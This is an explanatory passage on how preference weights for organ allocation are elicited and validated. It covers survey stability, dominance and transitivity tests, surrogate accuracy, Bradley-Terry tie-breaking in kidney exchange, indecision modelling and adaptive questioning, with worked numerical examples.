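A score for a whole country depends on average preferences, which can stay stable while individuals' preferences change. In *Stability of Willingness to Pay*, van der Pol, Watson and Boyers (2024) asked 909 British dental patients four times over three years how much they would pay to have their teeth scaled and polished. The average stayed at around £20, with no significant change in any year, because increases and decreases roughly cancelled out. Only 15.6% of the patients gave the same amount all four times, and 27.3% changed their answer by at least three steps on the list of amounts.

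van der Pol and colleagues conclude that such estimates have a reasonable "shelf life". Teeth cleaning is familiar and fairly uncontroversial, however, and these patients were used to paying for it. Few people have ever thought about how to rank kidney patients, and a news story about a transplant scandal could push many of them in the same direction at once. The changes would then add up instead of cancelling out.

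Average preferences do seem to change over several decades. Until recently, NICE, the body that judges whether treatments are worth their cost to the British health service, relied on public values for states of health that dated from the early 1990s. *A United Kingdom Value Set for the EQ-5D-5L* reports new values, collected from 1,200 people in 2023 using the time trade-off. Anxiety, depression and the ability to carry out usual activities now count for more, and mobility and self-care for relatively less, according to *Seven reflections on the UK EQ-5D-5L value set* by OHE, a health economics research organisation. OHE warns that the questionnaire and valuation method also changed, which may explain some of the difference. NICE confirmed in August 2026 that it would adopt the new values, according to *NICE has updated how it values quality of life* by the ABPI, the pharmaceutical industry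 association.

Preference weights for one familiar service were still usable after three years, but the values behind QALYs were probably out of date after thirty. Neither case shows exactly how long weights for organ allocation will last, so it makes more sense to look for signs that they are out of date than to pick a fixed number of years. Some events should prompt a new survey, such as a redesigned rating scale, a treatment that makes waiting much less harmful, or a large change in who needs transplants. Between such events, an organ network could ask a new sample a few of the original questions every few years.

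Such a check would detect only fairly large changes. With 1,000 people in each of two surveys and a split near 57/43, the result has to move by more than about 4 percentage points to stand out from sampling error. If 15% of answers are flips (the opposite of what the respondent believes), true opinion has to move by about 6 points to shift the result that much. A change in the error rate can also look like a change in values. If careless respondents to the later survey flipped 25% of their answers, a true 60/40 split would appear as 55/45 instead of 57/43, with no change in opinion. Each survey should therefore repeat some questions to the same people within a few days, so that the network can estimate the error rate and correct for it before changing anyone's place in line.

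## How elicited preferences are validated

Even after an organ network corrects a survey for random error, the resulting weight may measure the wrong thing. Validation checks for this by testing whether people's answers are consistent, repeatable, predictive and endorsed by the people who gave them. Researchers call results internally valid if the answers fit together as choice theory requires, and externally valid if they match what people do outside the survey. In *Six Tests for Assessing the Validity and Reliability of a Discrete-Choice Experiment*, Janssen and Bridges (2016) illustrate the usual range of tests with a survey of diabetes patients. They check whether respondents decide on one attribute alone or ignore some attributes, whether a second version of the survey or a later repeat gives the same results, and whether the results predict other answers and real behaviour. The tests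 below run roughly from weakest to strongest.

### Whether respondents understood the question

Attention checks require respondents to pick a particular answer, and a comprehension question might ask which of two patients has waited longer. Failing either is a reason to doubt a respondent's other answers, but passing shows little, because someone can read "five years on the waiting list" correctly without knowing what five years of dialysis involve or having any view on whether those years should count.

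*Respondent Understanding in Discrete Choice Experiments*, a review of 75 studies, found that researchers mainly assess understanding through interviews before the survey, tests of rationality within it, and respondents' own reports. Very few considered whether respondents were engaged with the task. *How are debriefing questions used in health discrete choice experiments?* surveyed researchers about the questions they use to ask respondents how they found the task. On average, they analysed 37% of these questions and used the results less than half the time.

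### Dominated options and circular choices

A dominance test offers a choice in which one option is at least as good on every attribute and better on at least one. *Assessing Rationality in Discrete Choice Experiments in Health* examined 112 discrete choice experiments (DCEs), 28 of which included such a test. The share of respondents who picked the worse option ranged from 0% to 21%. Healthcare Economist's *Respondent selection of dominated choices in discrete choice experiments* (2026) lists possible reasons, including inattention, misunderstanding, rules of thumb and reactions to the labels on the options.

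The logit formula predicts some failures. In the earlier kidney example, each life-year gained was worth 0.10 and each year waited 0.20. A patient who would gain 4 more life-years than another and has waited 2 years longer is ahead by 0.8, and the formula predicts that 31% of choices will still go to the other patient. If the gaps are 20 life-years and 5 years of waiting, the lead is 3.0 and the predicted failure rate is about 5%. A count of failures therefore means little unless it is compared with the number the formula predicts. *Assessing Rationality* made this comparison for 15 choice sets and found more failures than expected in only two.

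Dominance tests also assume that everyone agrees which level of each attribute is better. It is reasonable to assume that people prefer less skin irritation from a glucose monitor. But in organ allocation, a respondent might choose the patient with less to gain out of concern for people with poorer prospects. A researcher who records that choice as an error imposes their own principle on the data.

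A transitivity test checks whether someone who prefers patient A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. If each answer has a 15% chance of being wrong, about 13% of people with consistent preferences will fail. Someone answering at random will fail only 25% of the time. Researchers rarely use the test. Johnson, Yang and Reed, in *The Internal Validity of Discrete Choice Experiment Data*, found it in only three sets of results, with no failures. Repeated questions produced the most failures of any check they examined.

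Internal consistency tests, such as the consistency ratio in the analytic hierarchy process, measure only how a person's answers relate to each other, so someone who always picks the younger patient without reading anything else can pass them all.

### Other methods and held-out answers

Asking the same people in a different format is a harder test, because a weight that appears in both formats is less likely to be caused by the format. The two methods in the Dutch glucose monitor survey gave very different weights, so at least one set of weights is wrong, but the comparison doesn't show which. Agreement can also be misleading if the methods share a flaw. For example, two surveys that describe patients' ages but not their expected survival will probably both overstate how much people care about age.

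Researchers can also hold back some of a person's answers, fit a model to the rest and see how many of the held-back answers it predicts. This catches models that only reproduce the answers used to build them. The accuracy needs a benchmark. If people contradict their own views 15% of the time, even a perfect account of their values will predict only 85% of their answers. And if most of the questions are easy, almost any weights will predict the answers well.

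Even when a model predicts well, the correct weights may remain uncertain. In the first example, moving from equal weights on urgency and benefit to 40% and 60% changed which patient got the organ. But if patients' ratings are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and urgency is unrelated to benefit, the two policies agree on about 94% of pairs. Suppose a respondent believes in equal weights and errs 15% of the time. The equal-weight model will predict 85% of the answers and the 40/60 model about 80%, a difference of one answer in a test with 20 held-out questions.

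### What people go on to do

Some discrete choice experiments (DCEs) ask about choices that respondents later face in real life. Researchers then assess the model's predictions as they would a medical test, using sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is the share of correct predictions among people who took up the service, and specificity is the share among those who did not. The table shows the counts for 247 Dutch parents deciding whether to have a newborn vaccinated against hepatitis B.

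| | Model predicted yes | Model predicted no |
|---|---|---|
| Parents had the child vaccinated | 191 | 17 |
| Parents did not | 33 | 6 |

The model correctly predicted the answers of 191 of the 208 parents who said yes (92% sensitivity) and 6 of the 39 who said no (15% specificity). Overall, it was correct for 197 of the 247 parents (80%). Predicting yes for every parent would have been correct for 208 (84%).

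Quaife, Terris-Prestholt and colleagues (2018) pooled six studies in *How well do discrete choice experiments predict health choices?* and found a sensitivity of 88% and a specificity of 34%. Models based on these experiments predicted uptake for 88% of the people who took up a service, but also for 66% of those who did not. The area under the curve was 0.60, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Quaife and colleagues call the accuracy moderate and consider predictions of uptake reliable enough for planning services.

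The models' predictions of uptake look reliable mainly because uptake was common. They were right in 636 of 844 observations, but predicting that everyone would say yes would have been right in 638. In the one study where uptake was uncommon, about health checks in pharmacies, the model predicted that 88 people would accept and only 30 did.

Newer studies have done better. *Prediction accuracy of discrete choice experiments in health-related research* (Zhang, Ho and colleagues, 2025) pooled ten of them and found a sensitivity of 89%, a specificity of 52% and an area under the curve of 0.81. By its counts, the models predicted correctly about 83% of the time, against 72% for assuming universal uptake. The size of this improvement is uncertain, because without three studies from one research team, sensitivity falls to 85% and specificity to 39%. The two reviews also counted the same sleep apnoea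 study differently. Its specificity for two treatments was 33% and 50% in the first review, but 63% and 80% in the second.

None of the 14 studies Zhang and colleagues reviewed tested whether the trade-offs between attributes held outside the survey, which is the more important gap for a composite allocation score. Quaife and colleagues note that the choice-modelling literature considers relative importance more dependable than predicted uptake, which would support using surveys to set allocation weights. However, a Dutch study of hospital choice gives some reason for caution. Its model predicted that 58.5% of breast cancer patients would choose a hospital known for superior care, but 21.7% did. Most went to hospitals nearby, so the survey seems to have understated how much convenience matters.

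Behaviour is an imperfect standard too, because doctors, partners and parents influence medical choices, and patients don't always get the care they ask for. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* cites a study in which the orders in patients' medical records matched their stated wishes only 30.2% of the time. The mismatch is not good evidence that the other patients misreported what they wanted.

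### Predicting another person's wishes

When patients can't decide for themselves, a surrogate, usually a close relative, tries to choose as the patient would have. Researchers test surrogates by giving patients and surrogates the same hypothetical scenarios and comparing their answers. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006) reviewed 16 such studies, with 2,595 patient-surrogate pairs and 19,526 paired answers. Surrogates predicted the patient's choice correctly 68% of the time. Surrogates whom patients had chosen did no better than next of kin, and earlier conversations about the patient's wishes didn't improve accuracy.

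Clayton, Supiano and colleagues (2024), in *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, later found that surrogates predicted patients' preferences with similar accuracy in studies that included scenarios of cognitive impairment. The median was 71%, and half of the results lay between 64% and 75%. In a trial with only 14 pairs of patients and surrogates, all the surrogates who watched a video of a patient with advanced dementia predicted correctly, compared with a third of those who heard only a description. Some errors may therefore occur because surrogates fail to picture the illness.

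People can be confident that they know someone else's preferences and still be wrong, so their judgments need to be tested. In *I Wish I Knew*, Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues (2025) studied 667 Swiss people aged 50 or over, more than 80% of whom felt that they knew their partner's wishes rather well or very well. On average, they matched their partner's exact answer on 5.1 of 11 questions about the end of life, but correctly judged whether something was important to their partner at all on 8.6 of 11. Committee members who speak for others may likewise be able to judge what matters to them, but allocation weights also require knowing how much it matters.

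Raw agreement can also make surrogates look better informed than they are. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers: informed consent in hypothetical acute stroke scenarios*, 200 pairs considered a clot-dissolving drug for stroke. Both said yes in 191 pairs and both said no in one, which is 96% agreement. But 97.5% of patients and 97.5% of surrogates said yes, so two unconnected groups with those views would agree 95.1% of the time. Kappa is therefore only

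(0.960 − 0.951) / (1 − 0.951) ≈ 0.18

*How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) presents a simple rule based on public opinion. The rule predicts that patients want life-saving treatment if they have at least a 1% chance of regaining the ability to reason, remember and communicate. It was right in 78.5% of cases, and surrogates, who knew the patients, were right in 78.4% of the same cases.

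### When there is no later choice to check

Researchers can sometimes check a patient's stated preference against a later choice, for example by seeing whether someone who said they would refuse a higher-risk kidney does so when offered one. This isn't possible for incapacitated patients because, as Shalowitz and colleagues point out, nobody can find out what they want at the time. The check is almost never available for views about who should get an organ, because members of the public don't allocate kidneys and transplant teams' decisions partly reflect the rules they work under.

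The study that comes closest to a real test, described in Zhang and colleagues' review, gave a discrete choice experiment to past and present members of a Welsh committee that advises on new medicines. Models based on their answers correctly predicted 64% of the committee's actual decisions. The published percentages are consistent with 39 decisions split 28 to 11. If so, always guessing the more common outcome would have been right 72% of the time. Even a perfect match would have shown only that members' stated preferences reflected how they decide, and the public may want committees to decide differently.

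People give different answers about fairness within two weeks, so a single answer can't simply be taken as a person's view. An outside check is needed to determine which answer represents them.

One possible check is reflective endorsement, in which the researcher shows respondents the weights estimated from their answers, along with some patients ranked by those weights, and asks whether they accept the result. This adds a judgement that the original choices did not contain, and respondents who object can say why. But people may accept almost anything that looks official, so a fair test would show some respondents a stranger's weights instead. If 80% accept their own weights and 75% accept a stranger's, endorsement provides very little evidence that the weights reflect respondents' values.

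Deliberation, as in the Maryland forums, is a second candidate for validating preferences. About half of the participants changed their answers on moving ventilators between patients, but that does not show that the new answers were better. Running several forums with different facilitators and experts would help show what caused the changes. If the results depend on the facilitator, they are of little use. If groups that start far apart end up with similar weights, the arguments are probably responsible, though all the groups could have absorbed the same mistake from their briefing material.

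The third reply is to show respondents a forecast of what their weights would do, such as how many people would die waiting and who they would be, and then let them revise the weights. This would help respondents who had misjudged what a principle leads to. It works less well for someone who believes that years of waiting give a patient a claim to the resource whatever the effect on overall outcomes, because the forecast leaves out what that person cares about. The presentation also needs testing. If people choose different weights depending on whether they see deaths prevented or years of life gained, the forecast has introduced a framing effect.

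None of these tests supplies the missing fact. But if people still accept a weight after a decoy, a good argument against it and an honest forecast, the weight has survived tests it could have failed, which supports it more than internal consistency can.

### Leaving people out

Researchers often exclude respondents who fail validity checks, as in 46% of the studies with a dominance test in *Assessing Rationality*. MacDonald, Gonzalez Sepulveda and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Preferences or Simplifying Heuristics?*, report that there is no standard for how many failures make someone's data unacceptable. Excluding these respondents makes the remaining answers more consistent, almost by definition, but not necessarily more representative of the community.

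The checks misclassify some respondents, so *The Sensitivity and Specificity of Repeated and Dominant Choice Tasks* assesses them as diagnostic tests. Suppose 100 of 1,000 respondents click at random, and the other 900 answer carefully but get the dominance question wrong 5% of the time. The question would catch 50 of the random clickers, because the other 50 would guess right. It would also catch 45 careful respondents, so nearly half of those excluded would be careful people who made one mistake.

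Excluding respondents who fail a check can also change the result if the failures are concentrated in one group. For example, a survey might have 100 respondents, 20 of whom answer in a second language. If 75% of that group and 45% of the other 80 would prioritize the patient who has waited longest, 51% of all respondents support this principle. If half of the second-language group and a tenth of the rest then fail a check, 82 people remain and support drops to 48.7%, even though no one's preference has changed.

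Some apparent failures reflect deliberate views. A respondent who always chooses the child may be saving effort or may believe that children come first. MacDonald and colleagues used a statistical model to look for people who decide on a single attribute. They found that a respondent had to follow that attribute in 8 to 10 choices, depending on the attribute, to have an even chance of belonging to this group. They recommend treating failures as unexpected answers that call for further inquiry. In *Rationalising the 'irrational'*, Ryan, Watson and Entwistle investigated such answers by having people think aloud while they chose. *Deleting 'irrational' responses from discrete choice experiments* (2006) asks whether researchers who delete answers are investigating preferences or imposing them.

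Keeping every respondent can also distort the results. Random answers shrink the coefficients, so a group that finds the survey hard will appear to care less about everything. *Taste or Scale?* (2026) warns that differences in consistency can look like differences in preference. Suppose one group's coefficients are 0.10 for a life-year and 0.20 for a year of waiting, and another's are 0.05 and 0.10. Both groups value a year of waiting at two life-years, but a model that pools them will be influenced more by the first group. It is better to estimate consistency separately for each group and to exclude only respondents who show several independent signs of not having read the questions.

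### What a validation report should contain

Reporting is still patchy. *The Evolving Landscape of Discrete Choice Experiments in Health Economics* (Nouwens, Marceta and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 1,279 discrete choice experiments from 2018 to 2023 and concluded that researchers too often overlook validity tests. *Preferences for AI-Enabled Health Care Technologies* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applied a reporting checklist called DIRECT to surveys about medical AI. An allocation weight needs more than a well-reported survey, because it will decide who gets an organ.

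Suppose a survey of 1,000 people gives waiting time one third of the total weight and life-years gained two thirds. A committee should expect to see the following before adopting those figures, with invented results here to show the form:

1. The exact question and the range of each attribute. The one-third weight applies to waits of 0 to 5 years and gains of 0 to 20 life-years, and the network must recalculate it if either range changes.
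2. Who was invited, who finished and who is on the waiting list, by group. If a group is scarcer in the sample than on the list, as ethnic minority patients were in the British kidney survey, the report gives its weights separately or says that it had too few members to estimate them.
3. What people misunderstood. In trial interviews, 4 of 20 people took "life-years gained" to mean total years left to live, so the researchers rewrote the description and tested it again.
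4. Failures on each check next to the number expected. 55 people chose a patient who was worse on both attributes by the full range, and the model predicts about 47.
5. The error rate from questions repeated within a few days. People gave the same answer 74.5% of the time, which implies that 15% of answers were wrong.
6. The weight from a second method, and its effect on patients. Swing weighting gives waiting time 25% instead of 33%. If ratings are evenly spread and unrelated, about 4% of pairs of patients would change places. The network should also rerun past matches to see how often the first offer would have gone to someone else.
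7. Accuracy on held-out answers, with a floor and a ceiling. The model predicts 78%, compared with 60% for always naming the more popular patient and 85% for a perfect model of people who err at the rate in item 5.
8. Results with and without exclusions. Waiting time gets 33% of the weight from the full sample and 29% without the 90 people who failed two or more checks. 40 of those 90 were answering in a second language, so the committee should use the full sample until someone has found out why they failed.
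9. Endorsement, including the refusals. After seeing ranked patients and a forecast of deaths and survival, 72% accept the weights and 41% accept a decoy set. Of those who reject the real weights, most say that waiting should count for more, and the report prints their reasons.

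## Statistical models of people's choices between patients

The methods described so far produce weights for a committee to consider. Computer scientists have also tried to build people's choices directly into matching software. *Adapting a kidney exchange algorithm to align with human values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020) works through the whole procedure, starting with an open question about what should matter and ending with simulated transplants. Most later studies of this kind refer to it.

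A kidney exchange helps patients who have a willing living donor with an incompatible kidney. Two such pairs can swap donors, or several can trade in a circle. Circles usually include two to four pairs at most, because all the operations have to happen at the same time so that no donor can back out once their own patient has a kidney. Software looks for the set of swaps that gives the most transplants, and often several sets tie. For example, if one pair can swap with either of two others, one of those two will go without. Standard software picks whichever of the tied sets it happens to find. Freedman and colleagues wanted to use the public's values to choose between them.

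### From open answers to scores

Freedman and colleagues first asked 100 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to name four patient attributes that a kidney policy "morally ought to take into account" and four that it ought not. Participants named age 80 times as something that ought to count and 10 times as something that ought not. The corresponding counts were 53 and 5 for health behaviour such as diet and drug use, 44 and 9 for general health, and 18 and 5 for dependants. The researchers kept the first three attributes because mentions dropped sharply after general health.

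That cut-off is questionable because the counts reflect what came to people's minds, and the instructions had mentioned age as an example. When people were asked directly about dependants, as in surveys in Australia and Britain, there was considerable support for taking them into account.

In a second survey, 289 new participants chose between patients who were 30 or 70 years old, had one drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and had either no other major health problem or skin cancer in remission. This gives eight profiles and 28 possible pairs. Everyone judged all 28, for a total of 8,092 choices.

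The Bradley-Terry model turns such choices into scores. It gives each profile i a positive score pᵢ and assumes that the probability of choosing i over j is

P(i over j) = pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ)

This is the logit formula from discrete choice experiments in another notation, with V as the logarithm of p. Suppose 100 people compare three patients, and 63 choose a over b, 72 choose a over c, and 58 choose b over c. With a's score fixed at 1.00, the best estimates are 0.57 for b and 0.40 for c. These scores predict shares of 64%, 71% and 59%, which differ slightly from the observed shares because only two scores can be adjusted to fit three percentages.

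Freedman and colleagues estimated the scores in two ways. The direct method gives each profile its own score. The attribute-based method assumes a weighted sum, which in this notation means that each disadvantage multiplies the score by a fixed factor.

| Profile | Share of its comparisons won | Direct score | Attribute-based score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30, light drinker, healthy | 94.0% | 1.000 | 1.000 |
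| 30, light drinker, past cancer | 76.8% | 0.236 | 0.291 |
| 30, heavy drinker, healthy | 63.2% | 0.103 | 0.132 |
| 70, light drinker, healthy | 56.1% | 0.070 | 0.089 |
| 30, heavy drinker, past cancer | 43.5% | 0.036 | 0.038 |
| 70, light drinker, past cancer | 36.3% | 0.024 | 0.026 |
| 70, heavy drinker, healthy | 23.6% | 0.011 | 0.012 |
| 70, heavy drinker, past cancer | 6.4% | 0.003 | 0.003 |

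The published table seems to attach some of the attribute-based scores to the wrong profiles. The order here fits the model's arithmetic, in which the scores for past cancer (0.291) and heavy drinking (0.132) are multiplied to give 0.038 for a profile with both. In this order, the two methods rank the profiles identically.

The scores measure how reliably people choose one profile over another, not how much more they value it. A healthy young light drinker scores 1.000 and an otherwise identical patient who has had cancer scores 0.236, so the model predicts that 81% of choices between them will favour the first. This doesn't mean that a transplant for the first patient is worth four times as much. If everyone thought the first patient's claim was very slightly stronger, nearly all choices would favour that patient and the ratio of their scores would be enormous.

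### Why use the scores only to break ties

Freedman and colleagues therefore did not let the scores affect how many people are treated. The first run of their software ignores the profiles and finds the largest number of patients who can be matched, Q. The second run finds the set of swaps with the highest total score among those that match at least Q patients. The software always chooses a three-way swap over a two-way swap, whoever is in it, so a badly estimated score can't deprive anyone of a transplant on that day without giving one to somebody else.

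The effect on who gets matched was still large. Freedman and colleagues simulated five years of daily matching 20 times with each version of the software. Both versions matched about 61.7% of pairs overall. The standard version matched every profile at about that rate, while the tie-breaking version matched the top profile nearly twice as often as the bottom one. Almost all of the difference was among pairs that are hard to match because the patient has type O blood or the donor has type AB. Both versions matched the other pairs at about the same high rate.

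The results hardly changed when Freedman and colleagues replaced the original scores with evenly spaced numbers in the same order, from 1 down to 0.993. The new scores could have changed which swaps were chosen. Under the original scores, a set of swaps containing one patient with the top profile and one with the bottom profile (1.003) is chosen over a set containing two patients with the second-ranked profile (0.472). Under the evenly spaced scores, the second set would be chosen, by 1.998 to 1.993. Such cases were apparently too rare to show up in the totals.

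Tie-breaking protects patients well against scores of the wrong size, but much less against scores in the wrong order. A 70-year-old heavy drinker with type O blood is considerably worse off if the public's ranking is mistaken. Tie-breaking also doesn't offer this protection when allocating organs from deceased donors. Each kidney allows one transplant whoever receives it, so all compatible candidates tie on the number of transplants, and the weights alone would decide who gets the kidney.

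Freedman and colleagues present the work as a proof of concept and advise against using their scores in a real exchange. They want patients, donors and surgeons to take part, and they want whoever makes the judgements to have expert advice, such as on the outlook for someone with skin cancer in remission.

### Whether people add up points

Each attribute had only two levels, and a straight line fits any two points, so the survey could not have shown whether, say, the step from 30 to 50 matters as much as the step from 50 to 70. The close match between the two sets of scores is therefore only limited evidence that a weighted sum describes moral judgement well.

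The interviews in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* give a better idea of how people reason. Between January and July 2024, 20 Americans explained aloud which patient in each of three pairs should get a kidney. Ten used thresholds or other nonlinear rules. One participant thought the suffering was enormous whether one child or two lost a parent, and so considered only whether a patient had any dependants. Others weighed waiting time only once it reached about five years, because the interviewers had told them that patients on dialysis live for 5 to 10 years on average.

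A composite allocation score can handle thresholds like these, since a rating scale can include a step, but interactions between attributes are harder. Two participants thought that a patient's children should count only if the children were young, or if the patient was young enough for that to be likely. A sum of separate ratings cannot represent this condition unless the designers add an attribute that combines having children with age.

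Several participants also ignored small differences, which can produce choices that no score can reproduce. For example, a respondent might choose whoever has waited longer, unless the waiting times differ by two years or less, in which case they choose whoever would gain more life-years.

| | Years waited | Life-years gained |
|---|---|---|
| Patient A | 0 | 12 |
| Patient B | 2 | 11 |
| Patient C | 4 | 10 |

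A respondent might choose patient A over B and B over C based on life-years, but C over A based on waiting time. No set of scores can reproduce all three choices. The respondent would fail a transitivity test despite following their own rule perfectly. An allocation policy has to contradict at least one of these choices, so in such cases it can't simply copy how people choose.

When the interviewers described five ways of deciding, many participants said that weighting attributes came closest to what they did. They could say which attributes mattered more, but could not give numerical weights. For the third pair, one participant decided by life-years alone and another by waiting time alone, and they chose different patients.

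While explaining their views, four of the 20 participants changed their minds about whether an attribute mattered. One had dismissed working hours as irrelevant, then began to treat them as a sign of quality of life. Keswani and colleagues argue that a system aligned with people's values should account for legitimate changes in moral reasoning. This change looks legitimate because the participant could give a reason for it.

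Thirteen participants thought AI could be useful for such decisions, but 17 wanted caution and substantial human oversight. One liked the idea of following a computer's answer without feeling guilty. Another was afraid the sense that a person's life has value would disappear. In organ allocation, software already ranks the candidates in every match run, so the oversight participants wanted would mostly concern who writes the rule and who can make exceptions to it.

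### People who would rather not choose

Most of these surveys force people to pick a patient. In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) tested how this affects the data. They gave two groups 15 choices between patients who could receive a kidney, and let one group also answer that a coin flip should decide. In the table, the majority patient is the one in each pair who got more votes.

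| | Majority patient | Minority patient | Coin flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had to choose (60 people) | 751 (83%) | 149 (17%) | – |
| Could flip a coin (62 people) | 581 (62%) | 74 (8%) | 275 (30%) |

Many of the people who asked for a coin flip seem to have leaned towards one patient but didn't think their leaning should settle the matter. In the first group, where people had to choose, the majority patient got 83%. Counting each flip in the second group as half a vote for each patient, which assumes that people who want a flip have no preference, gives the majority patient 77%, significantly less than in the first group. Leaving out the flips gives 89%, which is too high. If the two groups were otherwise alike, people who had to choose gave the majority patient about 71% of the answers that would have been coin flips.

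McElfresh and colleagues describe two patients who are identical except that one has three drinks a week and the other has four. Participants who had to choose overwhelmingly gave the kidney to the patient who drank less, but most of those who could flip a coin instead preferred to do so. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to the forced choices would give the two patients very different scores. Software that used those scores to break ties would always favour the lighter drinker, although most people wanted to give both patients an equal chance.

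The reasons for indecision vary. In a second survey, with 132 people in each group and 40 pairs per person, McElfresh and colleagues fitted several models that treat the coin flip as a third option with its own score. In the simplest, the score for choosing patient i over patient j is u(i) − u(j), where u is the value the respondent places on each patient, and the score for the coin is a constant λ. Under this model, people flip mostly when they value the two patients about equally. In other models, people flip when both patients seem deserving, when neither does, or when each is better in some respect.

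Of the 106 people who used the coin at least once, a model in which people use it when the two patients seem close fit best for 29, and one in which they use it when both patients seem deserving fit best for 22. A neural network, which doesn't explain why people used the coin, fit best for 30. With only 20 answers to fit each person's model, these figures are better evidence that people differ than of why any one person hesitated. The reason matters for policy because someone who sees no real difference between two patients is in effect asking for a lottery, while someone who finds the choice unbearable may just want another person to make it.

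Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, separate indifference, where nothing much speaks for either option, from conflict, where strong priorities pull in opposite directions. In their simulations, letting people report indecision considerably reduced the number of questions needed to learn their preferences. This makes sense because "I can't decide" helps to locate the point where a preference switches, which a forced answer conceals. Language models would be poor substitutes here, since they rarely express indecision about kidney patients, as Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) found in *Who Gets the Kidney?*

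Flanigan and Si also prove that pairwise choices reveal nothing about some priorities, however many questions people answer. For example, someone may want a rule that doesn't disproportionately harm a protected group. Whether patient A or B should get a kidney then depends on who received the other kidneys, which a single pair doesn't show.

### Choosing the next question

Respondents tire, so it helps to ask only the questions that matter most. In *Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk*, Johnston, Blessenohl and colleagues (2023) tested software that picks each question based on the previous answers. Participants compared whole policies for allocating critical care beds to COVID-19 patients rather than comparing individual patients.

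The software keeps track of every set of weights that the answers so far allow. Suppose two policies have ratings for lives saved and equal access, and w is the weight a respondent gives to lives saved. Policy A rates 0.9 and 0.3, and policy B rates 0.6 and 0.7. At first w could be anything from 0 to 1. The software recommends B, because B is worth at least 0.6 whatever w is, while A could be worth as little as 0.3. If the respondent then says they prefer A, w must be above 4/7, or about 57%. Within that range A is worth at least 0.64, so A becomes the recommendation. In general, the software recommends the policy x that solves

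max over x of (min over u in U of u · x)

where U is the set of weights still possible. It chooses the question that will raise this guaranteed value the most, even if the respondent gives the least helpful answer. To allow for mistakes, it keeps weights that contradict the answers by a limited amount. Like the models above, it assumes a weighted sum, here over the results of each policy.

Johnston and colleagues simulated 25 policies using British data from April to July 2020, which gives 300 possible pairs. Each of 193 participants answered ten adaptive questions chosen by the software and ten chosen at random, and the order of the two sets varied between participants. Participants then compared the policies recommended from each set. The adaptive questions led to the preferred policy for 94 people and the random ones for 61, while 38 were indifferent. The reported 21% advantage is the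 difference between 94 and 61 as a share of the 155 people who had a preference.

This is decent evidence that adaptive questions make better use of people's time. It doesn't show that anyone got their favourite of the 25 policies, as Johnston and colleagues acknowledge. They also report that 128 participants gave a unique series of answers, which they take as a sign of diverse preferences. Random error could explain much of this variation. If people make a mistake on 15% of questions, only about one in five will answer ten questions without one, so even people with identical values would often give different answers.

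Adaptive questioning also tends to pick close calls, which people answer least consistently. A mistake near the start can affect which questions come later. Repeating one or two early questions towards the end would help guard against this and add little time.

### One model for each person or one for everyone

An allocation policy needs a single ranking, but researchers can model each person separately first or pool everyone's answers from the start. *Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning* (Sheraz, Skorburg and colleagues, 2024) compared these approaches on repeated choices between kidney patients, made by 30 people in one dataset and 80 in another. A third version added the stability of each participant's answers to the group model. The table shows how often each version correctly predicted held-out answers with three machine learning methods. XGBoost and random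 forests both combine many decision trees.

| | XGBoost | Random forest | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 people: individual models | 91.9% | 91.5% | 91.7% |
| 30 people: group model | 91.5% | 90.0% | 90.1% |
| 30 people: group model with stability | 91.7% | 89.9% | 90.3% |
| 80 people: individual models | 89.9% | 89.3% | 88.8% |
| 80 people: group model | 90.9% | 88.9% | 87.0% |
| 80 people: group model with stability | 90.9% | 89.1% | 86.3% |

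Sheraz and colleagues conclude that individual models consistently do best, which holds in five of the six comparisons with the group model. The exception is XGBoost on the larger dataset. The stability measure changed the group model's accuracy by less than one percentage point in either direction. The measure may still help decide whose answers need a follow-up question, a use that accuracy doesn't measure.

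A single model for everyone comes surprisingly close, given how much people disagree about these choices. One possible reason is that the models could use information about the respondents. In the smaller dataset, this included their city, time zone and the hour at which they answered, so the group model may have learned to identify individuals.

Most randomly generated pairs are also probably easy. Suppose 99% of people make the same choice on four fifths of the pairs, and people split 60/40 on the rest. A model that always predicts the majority's choice will be right 91% of the time (0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.6), about as often as the models in the table. It will still be wrong about 40% of people's choices on the contested pairs, so researchers should report accuracy on those pairs separately.

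A group model can also represent disagreement instead of averaging everyone's views. McElfresh and colleagues trained a mixture of two decision rules, each with its own weights, on choices from 100 people and tested how well it predicted forced choices across a population. The mixture assigned a typical probability of 59% to the answers people chose, compared with 57% for an ordinary logit model. The gain is small, but a committee can see from the mixture that there are two groups with different priorities.

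### What an accurate model can get wrong

High accuracy on new answers shows that a model has learned something about how people respond to pairs like those in the survey, but it is much weaker evidence about how they decide. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (Cousins, Keswani and colleagues, 2025) presents a model meant to allow for the habits people describe in interviews. The model learns a curve for each attribute, then adds up the results and compares the two patients. Each curve can be flat, bend or have a step, and can depend on the value of one other attribute.

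This model correctly predicted an average of 90% of kidney choices by 40 people, compared with 89% for an ordinary logistic model, which uses a plain weighted sum. Both models correctly predicted 90% of the choices by another 15 people. Cousins and colleagues also simulated a decision-maker whose rule was known. It gave a patient one point for gaining more life-years than the other patient, one for having any dependants and one for having waited more than six years, with some random error. Their model recovered the rule's two thresholds and correctly predicted 76% of the choices, while the logistic model missed both thresholds but still predicted 74%.

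The scores of a model with roughly the right rule and a model with the wrong rule can therefore differ by just two points, a gap that is hard to detect with a few hundred answers from a real person. For one participant, P4, the two models scored 78% and 76%, and each figure varied by 4 or 5 points depending on which answers Cousins and colleagues held back. Both models gave most weight to dependants and drinking. But the logistic model added the same amount for each dependant, while in the more flexible model a second dependant added little and life-years counted only for patients with no dependants. So the two models would give quite different recommendations about a parent of one and a parent of two.

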